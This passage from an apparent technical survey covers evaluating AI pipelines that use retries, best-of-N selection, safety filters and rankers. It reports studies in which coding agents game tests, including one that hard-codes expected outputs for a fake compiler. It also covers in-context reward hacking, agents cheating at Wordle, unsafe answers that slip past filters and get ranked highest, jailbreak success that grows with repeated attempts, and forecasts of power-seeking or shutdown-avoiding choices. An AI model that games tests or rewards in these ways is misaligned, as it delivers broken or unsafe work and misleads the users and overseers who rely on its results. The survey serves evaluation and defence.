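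Because these tasks have no honest solution that passes, the rates are much higher than one would expect on ordinary work. The experiments are more useful for showing which features of a pipeline matter. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change to the pipeline | Models and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Average of all models, software projects | 33% | 38% |
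| Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| A way to flag the task for a person and exit | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| A way to flag the task for a person and exit | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

Allowing several submissions also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks, though only from 80% to 83%. The exit option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests from the models nearly eliminated cheating but made them worse at the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance and blocked the simplest exploit, but left other exploits available.

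Agents can also fail in this way without intending to cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, the biggest being an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features in realistic ways without adding requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did far worse on the hidden ones. On one database task, a program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. Such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. An audit should count both, since the user receives broken software either way.

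The gap tended to be larger for bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, rose about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The trend is rough, because size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models also had larger gaps, consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues.

In one run, where the task was to build a compiler, the search discarded a real compiler in favour of a fake one. The real compiler, an early candidate, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The fake one stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

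Neither a longer search nor a fuller set of visible tests reliably narrowed the gap. It persisted as the agents took more steps, and the largest gaps often grew. When the experimenters added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened by 25 points on the compiler task.

### When each attempt sees the earlier scores

Many coding agents show the model its failed attempt and the test results, then ask it to try again. This often helps. Sakana AI found that feeding back error messages produced working programs more reliably than independent sampling with the same amount of computation. However, the model samples the second attempt from a different distribution, because the prompt now contains the first attempt and its test results. So p and the FPR can change from one attempt to the next, and the N-fold limit on selection no longer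 applies.

Two groups described the problem in 2024 as *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model's answers drift towards whatever raises the score even though its weights don't change. Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. In the other group's paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, with a second copy of the model as judge. Three people also rated each version. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

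A judge with the same model and instructions, but no history of earlier drafts, gave scores close to the human ratings. A judge's scores diverged significantly from the human ratings only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. These results suggest an easy check for a pipeline that uses a language model as its verifier. The evaluator can give the final answer to a copy of the judge that hasn't seen the earlier drafts and see whether the score drops.

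*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) compared single attempts with a loop in which the model saw its reward, reflected on it and tried again. It concludes that such a loop can make honest models exploit the reward. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to cheat by finding the hidden word. Three of the five models cheated. They often played several games before they first cheated, and almost always cheated again afterwards. The experiment covered only Wordle, with 20 runs for each of those three models, but a test of a single game would have missed most of the cheating.

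A safety test with fixed prompts has the same limitation, because it never shows the model a record of nine failed attempts and their scores. Drawing more answers to the original prompt doesn't fix this, so the evaluator has to run the loop. To study late attempts with less compute, they can save histories from real runs and draw many continuations from each one.

### Auditing the accepted answers

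An evaluator should run the complete pipeline, with its real retry limit and feedback, and check a sample of the answers it delivers. The pipeline's own tests can't find faults in these answers, because every delivered answer has already passed them. The evaluator should instead use tests that the pipeline never used, or have people read the answers.

The sample should cover both hard and easy tasks. The number of tries before acceptance is a convenient guide to difficulty, since the pipeline can record it automatically. If only 5% of a product's deliveries come from hard tasks, a random sample of 100 would contain about five hard tasks. Checking 30 answers from each level of difficulty would be enough to tell whether accuracy on the hard tasks was closer to 17% or 95%. The evaluator can then weight the results by how common each level is in real use. In pipelines with feedback, the results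 should also show the attempt number so readers can see whether late answers are worse.

The report should give a false acceptance rate for each level and define it, because people use the term for two very different numbers. In the example with p = 1%, the test accepts 5% of wrong answers, but 83% of accepted answers are wrong. Users experience the 83%, while the 5% helps a developer predict what the same test would do with another model. The audit can supply both. If w is the wrong share of accepted answers, a is the share of all tries that pass, and practically every rejected answer is wrong, then

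FPR = a × w / (a × w + 1 − a).

If the test rejects many correct answers, the evaluator also has to judge a sample of the rejected ones.

Impossible tasks give another estimate of the FPR without any judging, because every acceptance is an error. When users ask for something impossible, a pipeline with an FPR of 5% that allows 64 independent tries would deliver a wrong answer 96% of the time. Allowing fewer tries, or letting the model stop and ask for help, could prevent many of these errors.

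Automated checks will miss some exploits. According to Zhao and colleagues, *EvilGenie* (2025) found that language-model judges detected exploits better than held-out tests did. But on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, such judges caught 86–89% of cheating on the short problems and only 42–65% on the software projects. People should therefore read at least some of the accepted answers for large pieces of software. The held-out tests also have to stay out of the development process. If a developer keeps adjusting the retry limit or the instructions until those tests pass, they become part of the selection, and the next audit will need new ones.

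## Checking a safety filter followed by a ranking step

A pass-or-fail test makes mistakes, but it doesn't rank the answers it accepts. The painkiller pipeline adds a scorer after its safety classifier, and the scorer may rank the answers that the classifier wrongly accepted above the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues use the term *safety hacking* for cases where the pipeline delivers an unsafe answer that passed the learned safety filter. The filter's error rate isn't enough to predict how often this happens, because the scorer can make wrongly accepted answers more likely to reach the user.

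### How ranking amplifies the filter's mistakes

Take one prompt and any score t. Let S be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let U be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The pipeline is certain to deliver an unsafe answer if at least one of the N candidates falls in the unsafe group and none falls in the safe group. With independent candidates, the delivered rate is therefore at least

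(1 − S)^N − (1 − S − U)^N.

In the opposite case, where the batch contains a high-scoring safe answer and no high-scoring unsafe one, the pipeline can't deliver an unsafe answer. The delivered rate is therefore at most

1 − (1 − U)^N + (1 − S − U)^N.

Both limits hold for every t, so an evaluator can try many values of t and keep the tightest limits. Suppose U is 1% and S is 0.1% at some score t. With 100 candidates, the pipeline delivers an unsafe answer between 57% and 96% of the time. If U is 0.1% and S is 1%, the range is 4% to 43%.

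In the worst case, no safe answer scores above t, and the lower limit on the probability that the pipeline delivers an unsafe answer becomes 1 − (1 − U)^N. Wachi and colleagues give the example of U = 1%, where this limit is about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

The table shows this worst case for the painkiller question, where 1% of draws recommend a dangerous dose. In this worst case, every dangerous answer that passes the filter outscores every safe one.

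| Dangerous answers the filter catches | Delivered rate, N = 64 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 63% | 99% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

With 100 candidates and a hostile scorer, a filter that catches 99% of unsafe answers leaves the user no safer than a single unfiltered answer would. When unsafe answers rarely reach the user, halving the filter's miss rate has about the same effect as halving the number of candidates.

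A standard filter test may also overstate the filter's catch rate on the unsafe answers that the scorer would rank first, because the test weights all unsafe answers equally. If fluent, authoritative writing tends to make the classifier miss unsafe answers and the scorer rate them highly, the filter could catch 99% of unsafe answers overall but far fewer of those the scorer would rank first.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the rate of unsafe delivered answers approaches 100% as N grows if unsafe answers that pass the filter continue to occur at scores safe ones almost never reach. This can happen no matter how small the average errors of the filter and scorer are. Smaller errors still help at a realistic N. If one draw in 10,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outranks every safe answer, the pipeline needs about 30,000 candidates to have a 95% chance of delivering such an answer.

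### From simulated answers to a real model

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a case in which unsafe answers were rare and usually scored badly. Of all draws, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. Safe answers had an average score of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the unsafe scores varied five times as much. The share of delivered answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

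The difference in spread explains the result, as it does in Yano and colleagues' analysis of selection between right and wrong answers. A batch of 8,192 answers would contain, on average, between six and seven unsafe answers with scores above 1.6, and usually no safe answers scoring that high. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same spread, the rate of unsafe deliveries fell to zero by N = 32. Adding candidates therefore made the simulated pipeline much safer or much less safe, depending on the spread of the unsafe scores.

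The experiment with a real language model produced much smaller changes. Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to generate 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests, and filtered the answers with Llama Guard. They ranked the answers that passed with one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork. They then used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, to identify which delivered answers were unsafe.

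The delivered answer can be unsafe either because only unsafe answers passed the filter or because at least one safe answer passed but an unsafe one scored highest. The table shows how often each case occurred, as a share of the prompts that received an answer. Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Why the user received an unsafe answer | One candidate | Best of 256 with Beaver | Best of 256 with Skywork |
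|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe answers passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Extra candidates greatly reduced the first problem, because a batch of 256 nearly always contained a safe answer that passed the filter. They also created the second problem, which outweighed the benefit with the Beaver scorer but not with Skywork. The model, the candidates and the filter's decisions were the same for both scorers, so no test of the model or the filter could have shown which pipeline would be safer.

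Beaver's training may explain the difference. Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. A reward model that scores only helpfulness could well give a higher score to an answer that complies with a harmful request than to a refusal. If so, the common setup of filtering for safety and then ranking by quality is particularly vulnerable to safety hacking, because the quality score doesn't penalize harmful answers that the filter misses.

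The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been harmless. As a second check, Wachi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the answers for safety and usefulness. With Beaver, those ratings also got worse as N grew.

### More candidates mean fewer refusals

Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver experiment with another filter, Google's ShieldGemma. They set its threshold so that it accepted about the same share of answers as Llama Guard. Among prompts that received an answer, the rate of unsafe deliveries rose from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256, a smaller increase than before. The pipeline refused a prompt when the filter rejected every candidate, which happened on 14.2% of prompts with one candidate but only 1.3% with 256. As a share of all prompts, unsafe deliveries therefore rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

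This effect doesn't depend on the scorer, and it resembles what happens when a pipeline keeps retrying an impossible task. With enough candidates, even a strict filter will usually let at least one answer through, and if the request is harmful, the filter may well have passed that answer by mistake. A provider could reduce this risk by refusing whenever the filter rejects most of the batch, though Wachi and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

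In the ShieldGemma results, when both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter, Beaver selected an unsafe one 35% of the time. Together with the overall unsafe rate of 14.8%, this implies that for about 40% of answered prompts, at least one of the 256 candidates was unsafe and passed the filter. In the worst case, a scorer that always favoured unsafe answers would therefore have raised the overall rate to about 40%. A scorer that always favoured safe answers would have lowered it to 1%.

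### A robot with a faulty simulator

The proofs by Wachi and colleagues apply to pipelines that draw finished answers independently, filter them once and then rank them. They don't cover a system whose earlier choices affect its later options. Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied such a system, and their study included the robot test of soft best-of-N mentioned earlier. A model controlled a simulated robot arm in 60 task cases, such as placing fruit on a plate without touching a nearby human hand. It proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A verifier predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score. An episode could include up to 40 of these rounds.

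Khattar and colleagues deliberately gave the verifier one of three errors. Either its estimates of object positions were off, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction, or it underestimated or overestimated how strongly the arm would respond to commands. On average across the three errors, the share of episodes with a safety violation still fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With a perfect verifier it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed about four-fifths of the improvement.

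Results on some tasks got worse with more candidates. In a banana-placing task, the robot broke a safety rule in 4 of 10 episodes with five candidates and in 8 of 10 with 50. In the hardest group of tasks around people, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. A larger set of runs for that group gave a similar increase, from 13% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and with 60 cases and three kinds of error, some would probably have worsened by chance. A good average can hide a bad result on a particular task, but these examples don't show how common such results are.

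Khattar and colleagues did a more systematic analysis of *missed unsafe choices*, in which the robot selects an action that the verifier predicts to be safe but that breaks a rule. They took saved decisions from 40 of the cases, with the error in object positions, and applied a filter followed by a ranking step. The filter discarded every action predicted to be unsafe, and the ranking step picked the remaining action with the most progress. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidate actions to 161 with 75 candidates. The full set of 60 cases contained about 20,000 decisions, so both numbers are probably around 1% of those examined.

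Fewer refusals may account for part of the rise. At 268 decisions, none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the rule chose nothing and the count excluded those decisions. With 75 candidates, the rule always chose an action. The published counts don't show how many of the 66 additional unsafe choices came from those 268 decisions.

For the two errors in the arm's response, Khattar and colleagues counted what the robot did, and it always chose an action. Missed unsafe choices still rose with more candidates, from 17 to 50 for one error and from 16 to 42 for the other. Yet the share of episodes with any violation was lower with 75 candidates than with one. This suggests that extra candidates helped the robot avoid violations that the verifier could predict but led it into some that the verifier couldn't. A stricter rule based on the same predictions would not have prevented those unpredicted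 violations.

### Selection that makes answers safer

The result with Skywork is one of several in which selection reduced harm. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used selection as a defence against an attack that forces a model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase. The system sampled several continuations and delivered the one that Llama Guard rated safest, and the attack succeeded less often as the number of continuations increased. Because the safety model does the ranking itself, no separate quality score can favour a harmful answer that a filter missed. The remaining risk is that more sampling finds answers that Llama Guard wrongly rates as very safe.

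*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest improvements. Its method, InferenceGuard, builds an answer in blocks of 32 tokens and keeps the most promising continuations. A cost model adds up the harm in each partial answer, and the search heavily penalises any answer that exceeds a fixed safety budget. The table gives the share of answers within the budget for the language models Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which did. Beaver-7B is a separate model from the Beaver scorer.

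| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Best-of-200, cost subtracted from the score | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Best-of-200, heavy penalty for going over budget | 60.1% | 97.8% |
| InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 100% |

Selection among finished answers roughly doubled Alpaca's safety rate, and InferenceGuard tripled it. A provider that can't retrain an unsafe model would have good reason to try such methods. InferenceGuard also raised the average helpfulness score for both models, so it didn't make answers safer just by making them useless. A rival method that chose each token by safety cost kept 98.4% of Beaver-7B's answers within the budget, but the average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and the sample answers were barely coherent.

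However, Ji and colleagues measured safety with the same cost model that guided the search. The pipeline that Wachi and colleagues tested would score 100% on the prompts it answered if its own filter were the judge, because every answer it delivered had already passed Llama Guard. An evaluator would need a different judge to find out how many of InferenceGuard's answers were safe. Ji and colleagues also left jailbreaks to future work.

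### What the formal guarantees assume

Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their method is "almost surely" safe, meaning that it has zero probability of going over the budget. Their proof assigns an infinite cost to every answer that goes over the budget. Any policy that might produce such an answer then has an infinite average cost, so a policy with a finite average cost has zero probability of producing one.

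The proof assumes that the cost function is correct, that harm can only add to the total, that some policy can answer within the budget, and that the system has found the best policy. The working version replaces the infinite cost with a large finite one and searches a limited number of continuations, so it can fail, as it did on 9% of prompts with Alpaca. Ji and colleagues also report several negative average costs, which don't fit the assumption that harm can only add to the total. For a safety evaluator, the main gap is that the theorem treats the cost model as the definition of harm, so a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless still satisfies the guarantee.

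Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, offer a weaker guarantee that is easier to add to best-of-N. Their method ranks answers by

reward − λ × cost,

and uses a small set of prompts to find the λ at which the average cost meets a chosen limit. A limit on the average leaves room for serious failures. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero, but one user in ten receives a very harmful answer. The calibration may also fail if users' prompts differ from the ones in the set.

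The results also depended on the judge. A learned cost model rated answers from best-of-N without the penalty as highly harmful, and answers with the penalty as much safer. GPT-4o mini's ratings differed little between the two. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated, so it may have been rating general quality. That explanation is reasonable, but the cost model they preferred as a judge was similar to the one the method optimises against. Human ratings would have been more convincing than either model's.

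A statistical guarantee can cover a filter's mistakes if it is calculated from correctly labelled outcomes. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal risk control to put an upper limit on the risk from a model when an existing guardrail checks its output claim by claim. Such limits require the calibration examples and later ones to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means they could swap places without changing the statistics. A new group of users, or an attacker who looks for weaknesses in the guardrail, would break that condition.

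Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the need for a filter. Their method uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an answer from a model chosen at random and looks up the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

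and refuses to answer after R failed attempts. Suppose one of three models has a hidden tendency to write insecure code, and gives a particular insecure program a probability a million times as high as the other two do. With s = 2, the method would accept that program about three times in a million.

For any prompt and any definition of harm, the pipeline delivers harmful answers at most R times as often as the s safest models produce them on average. If those models write insecure code once in 100,000 answers and R is 10, the pipeline does so at most once in 10,000. This is a rare case where tests of the base models carry over to the whole pipeline with a known margin. But the pipeline will keep refusing unless the models often give similar probabilities to the same answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that language models may overlap very little. The method also offers little protection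 against jailbreaks that work on most of the models.

### Choosing a remedy

Only a better filter can keep unsafe answers from reaching the ranking step at all. It has to catch more of the unsafe answers that the scorer ranks highly. If the filter has learned to reject crude instructions for causing harm but still passes polished ones, its average accuracy may rise while the rate of unsafe answers delivered to users barely changes. A stricter threshold may also help, but it leads to more refusals, and it could backfire if it removes safe answers that would have ranked above the unsafe ones.

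Changing the scorer can be just as effective. In the Qwen experiment, with the same filter and N = 256, the rate of unsafe deliveries was roughly half as high with Skywork as with Beaver. The experiment covered up to 256 candidates, and the scorers may compare differently on larger batches or other kinds of request. A provider can also give harm more weight in the score, but has to choose the weight with safety in mind. Khattar and colleagues fitted the robot's weights to maximise average reward when the verifier misjudged object positions. The best fit gave the safety score a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

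A third approach limits how strongly the scorer can favour any answer. Soft best-of-N reduced the robot's violations by about two percentage points when Khattar and colleagues picked a suitable strength for each error. Wachi and colleagues propose *constrained pessimistic sampling*, which applies the weights from InferenceTimePessimism to the answers that pass the filter. It first restricts scores to a fixed range. No answer can then become more than

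1 + (range of scores) / β

times as likely as under a random choice among the admitted answers, whatever the value of N. Here β is the same setting as in InferenceTimePessimism.

In the simulation, the range was 4 and β was 1, so the cap was 5. Since 2.5% of admitted answers were unsafe, at most 12.5% of delivered answers could be unsafe. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, while ordinary best-of-N reached 99.96%. With β = 0.02, the cap was 201 and the unsafe rate reached 15% at the largest N.

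The cap can't remove unsafe answers that the filter admits. If a quarter of the admitted answers to a prompt are unsafe, even a random choice among them will deliver an unsafe one a quarter of the time. A cap also restricts a scorer that would have avoided those answers. With Skywork, constrained pessimistic sampling delivered unsafe answers on 8.7% of prompts, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. A cap is therefore most useful when nobody has checked how the scorer ranks the filter's mistakes, or when the provider expects to change the scorer without repeating the safety tests.

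## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A cap on selection limits the delivered rate to a multiple of the base rate, so it only helps an evaluator who knows the base rate. For many serious failures, the evaluator doesn't know it because none appeared in the test. A thousand clean answers show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and at that rate a million requests a day would still produce 3,000 failures a day. To get a useful estimate, the evaluator needs either an assumption about how risk varies between prompts or a way to make failures more common during the test.

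Selection makes the problem harder because a pipeline generates many more answers than its users see. Suppose each answer has a one in 10 million chance of a dangerous failure. A test of 100,000 single answers would find no failures 99% of the time. A product that answers 100,000 requests with best-of-64 generates 6.4 million candidates, and there is a 47% chance that at least one of them fails. Users see only 100,000 of the candidates, but the scorer ranks all of them, so a user would see the failure if the scorer ranked it above the other 63 candidates for that request.

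### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures from the prompts that came closest to causing one. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. This is the prompt's base rate, and it can be above zero even if the model refused every time in the test.

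Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts, so the method focuses on the largest quantiles. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts can estimate Q(1,000) but not Q(100,000).

To get further, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three that extreme-value theory (the statistics of unusually large values) predicts under fairly general conditions. In its upper tail,

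log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a share of 1/n for a larger n. They draw on an analogy with how language models improve during training to justify the Gumbel distribution, so the main evidence for the line is that it fits.

The line implies that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log Q(n) has then fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more steps take it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should fail on about 1.7% of single answers. If the second measurement had been about three times lower, the forecast would have been almost six times lower, so an error in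 a few of the highest scores can change the result a lot.

Jones and colleagues use the forecast quantiles to estimate three kinds of risk. The table compares their errors with those of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Meaning | Average error | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
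| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These results come from requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They made these forecasts for two Claude models and their pretrained base models.

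The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.) The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They come without a margin of error, so a developer would not know which ones to distrust.

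To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without generating answers. The same information could appear in many other wordings, so this probability may be far below the real risk. A smaller experiment sampled 100 or more answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, which is encouraging. However, 100 answers can't measure probabilities much below 1%, and this narrower range leaves less room for large errors.

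The method also worked for behaviour that doesn't require an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

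All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. The assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or customers start using it for something new. The forecasts can also be wrong when the distributions match. If one prompt in 50,000 is of an unusual and very risky kind, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of them, so the ten highest scores won't reflect the risk they pose.

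### Extrapolating from a limited number of attempts

Another way to find rare failures is to sample more answers to each request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra plots the model's robustness to jailbreaks against the number of attempts. Measuring such a curve up to thousands of attempts is expensive, so researchers try to predict the later part from the first part.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting ASR@N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. This is an any-of-N measure, despite the "best-of-N" in the title.

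SABER assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution across requests, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. A small α means many requests have a chance of success close to zero. As the number of attempts N grows large, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls in proportion to N^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived this result for repeated attempts at benchmark problems.

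An evaluator makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, finds the α and β that best explain the counts, and calculates

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and α is 0.4. The share still resisting after 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × (0.1)^0.4, or about 16%, so ASR@1,000 is 84%. With α = 0.8 it would be 94%. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, then, a smaller α means slower growth in risk, although they remark in passing that it means rapid growth. From the same starting point, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts with α = 0.4 and about 1,300 with α = 0.8.

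The evaluation of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline uses the observed success rate for each request, so it predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER allows for requests with small but nonzero chances of success. However, the true ASR@1,000 was above 72% in all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well SABER predicts failures that remain rare after 1,000 attempts.

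The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the first method had succeeded on 93% of requests and the second on 75%. A developer that fixed only the weakness with the higher single-attempt success rate could miss the one that is more dangerous when attackers try many times.

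In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues use a similar model but use more of their attempts on the prompts that have succeeded least. Easier prompts need less precise estimates, because a prompt with a 25% chance per attempt and one with a 75% chance will both almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to agents that learn from earlier failures or attackers that adapt. The attackers in OpenAI's graph do adapt, so an evaluator could not safely extend that curve with either formula.

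SABER's attempts also differ from a pipeline's candidates because each attempt can use a newly generated attack prompt, whereas a pipeline draws all N answers to the one prompt it received. To predict any-of-N for a pipeline, an evaluator would need to fit the model to repeated answers to fixed prompts.

### What the first 100 attempts leave open

Any such forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n draws per prompt generally don't determine the any-of-N rate for N greater than n, however many prompts the test includes. If a share q of prompts shows no success in n draws, the share with no success in N draws can lie anywhere from q^(N/n) to q unless a shape is assumed. The table applies these limits and SABER's formula to the example in which 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts.

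| How the chance of success varies between requests | Share that succeed within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 60% succeed almost at once and the rest never do | 60% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.2 | 75% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4 | 84% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.8 | 94% |
| Every request has the same chance | 99.99% |

The full set of success counts can narrow this range. If some requests succeeded 90 times and others twice, they can't all have the same chance of success. Singh and Singh calculated how much the counts help, using a public dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on harder maths problems, they found that with 16 draws per problem, the estimated share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 draws was uncertain by a factor of about 2,600. With 64 draws per problem, it was uncertain by only about 4%. These calculations assume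 an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real test would leave more uncertainty.

The Beta distribution can also fit badly. On a set of easier maths problems, it predicted that about 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 draws, but the estimate from 10,000 draws was about 0.2%. A single problem caused most of the discrepancy. The model solved that problem 13 times in 10,000 draws and every other problem at least a fifth of the time. If each success were a harmful answer, the Beta forecast would have overstated the risk on this set and understated it on the other three sets that Singh and Singh examined.

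For a product that draws 64 candidates, the evaluator can avoid this extrapolation by drawing at least 64 answers to each test prompt. The counts then give a direct estimate of the chance that at least one of 64 answers fails on those prompts. Testing more prompts makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the need for at least 64 answers per prompt.

### Making rare failures common enough to measure

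Forecasts still require estimates of small probabilities for individual prompts. *Importance sampling* provides these by drawing answers from a second model that fails more often, then giving each answer a weight to correct for the difference. If y is an answer, π(y) its probability under the base policy and q(y) its probability under the second model, the estimate of the base rate is the average over all draws of

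π(y)/q(y) if y is a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the base policy and one in a hundred under the second model. Each time the second model produces it, the evaluator counts it as 1/10,000 of a failure. The resulting estimate is correct on average, and the evaluator sees the failure after about 100 draws instead of a million.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the second model by adjusting the base model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common. They choose settings that keep it close enough to the original for the importance weights to be stable. On harmful requests and on tests of flattery and made-up facts, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one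 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling as an improvement to their method because it could estimate the probability of any harmful answer rather than of a fixed sentence.

Angell and colleagues also show why a single answer per prompt is a poor basis for such forecasts. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests and compared one answer to each request, generated by always choosing the most probable token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

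| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the answers, and even very rare mistakes matter here. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The judge probably made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, since 82% of requests to Olmo produced no flagged answer in 10,000. Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so a person should read the answers that contribute most to an estimate.

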